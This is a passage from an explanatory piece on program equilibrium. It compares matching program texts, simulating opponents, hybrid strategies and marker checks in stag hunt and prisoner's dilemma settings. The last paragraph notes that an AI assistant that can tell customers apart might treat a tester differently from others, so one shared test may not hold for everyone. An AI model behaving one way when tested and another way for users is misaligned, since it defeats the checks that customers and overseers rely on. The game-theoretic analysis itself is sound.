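In the stag hunt, the difficulty is being sure that the other player will hunt stag. Two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. A correct prediction that the other will hunt stag is therefore reason enough to do the same. The tests that fail in the standard game fail because a player gains by fooling them. In the stag hunt even a code word works, because someone who forges it and hunts hare gets 3 instead of 4.

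### What each method asks of the players

Matching avoids the long simulations and proofs that prediction can require during play, but the players must agree on a text beforehand, which is harder in larger groups. If each of ten players independently has a 95% chance of submitting the agreed text, all ten do so only about 60% of the time. With Tennenholtz's program, a single mismatch triggers punishment. Simulation tolerates differences in wording, but each extra player can multiply the number of runs.

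The agreed text may also favour one player. Grounded FairBots written by different people get 3 each in the standard game without agreeing on a text. A suitable noisy similarity score also rules out unequal payoffs in the best equilibria. But prediction doesn't always determine which equilibrium the players reach. When Kovařík and colleagues gave Alice and Bobble two incompatible ways to cooperate, the game had more than one equilibrium in which Alice simulates.

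### Matching first and predicting afterwards

A program can use both methods by first comparing its text with the other program's. If the texts are identical, it cooperates, and if they differ, it behaves like a grounded FairBot. This hybrid needs no simulation against its own copy and gets the same payoffs as the grounded FairBot against every other program in the first table. Its second stage still needs the random first line to stop two slightly different versions from simulating each other forever.

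The hybrid saves k whenever it meets a copy of itself. If half the population are hybrids, evenly divided between ten texts, it meets a copy in 5% of its games. If all the hybrids use one text, that rises to 50%, but then plain matching would have found every willing partner. The hybrid is most useful between these extremes, for example when most players use a standard program and a minority have modified it. Exact-match programs don't cooperate with it, because they reject its text regardless of what its second stage would do.

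Matching can help more when there are several players. Comparing texts shows whose program has changed, while seeing a program defect in simulation may not. An equilibrium only has to withstand one player deviating at a time, so each hybrid can accept the players whose texts match its own and simulate only the one whose text differs. In the three-player dilemma where each player gives 1 to everyone or keeps 2, a player who always defects gains 1 and loses 2(1 − ε), and so has no net gain if ε is at most 1/2. Simulating one randomly chosen opponent required ε to be at most 1/3. However, if two or more players submit different texts, the number of simulations can multiply again.

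Another combination uses a simple marker and checks only some of the players who carry it. Suppose a program has a 2/3 probability of trusting a marked opponent without checking, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its action. The program is a grounded FairBot towards marked opponents, with ε at its upper limit of 2/3. Forging the marker brings no gain, but the program's owner still averages only 1/3 against a committed defector who carries it.

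Players can also reuse one prediction by matching. If someone has already tested a particular version of Bobble's assistant, other customers only need to confirm that they are getting the same version. A $7,000 simulation shared between 100 customers costs each of them $70. The test result applies to the other customers only if the assistant treats them as it treated the tester, which identical code doesn't guarantee when it can distinguish between customers.
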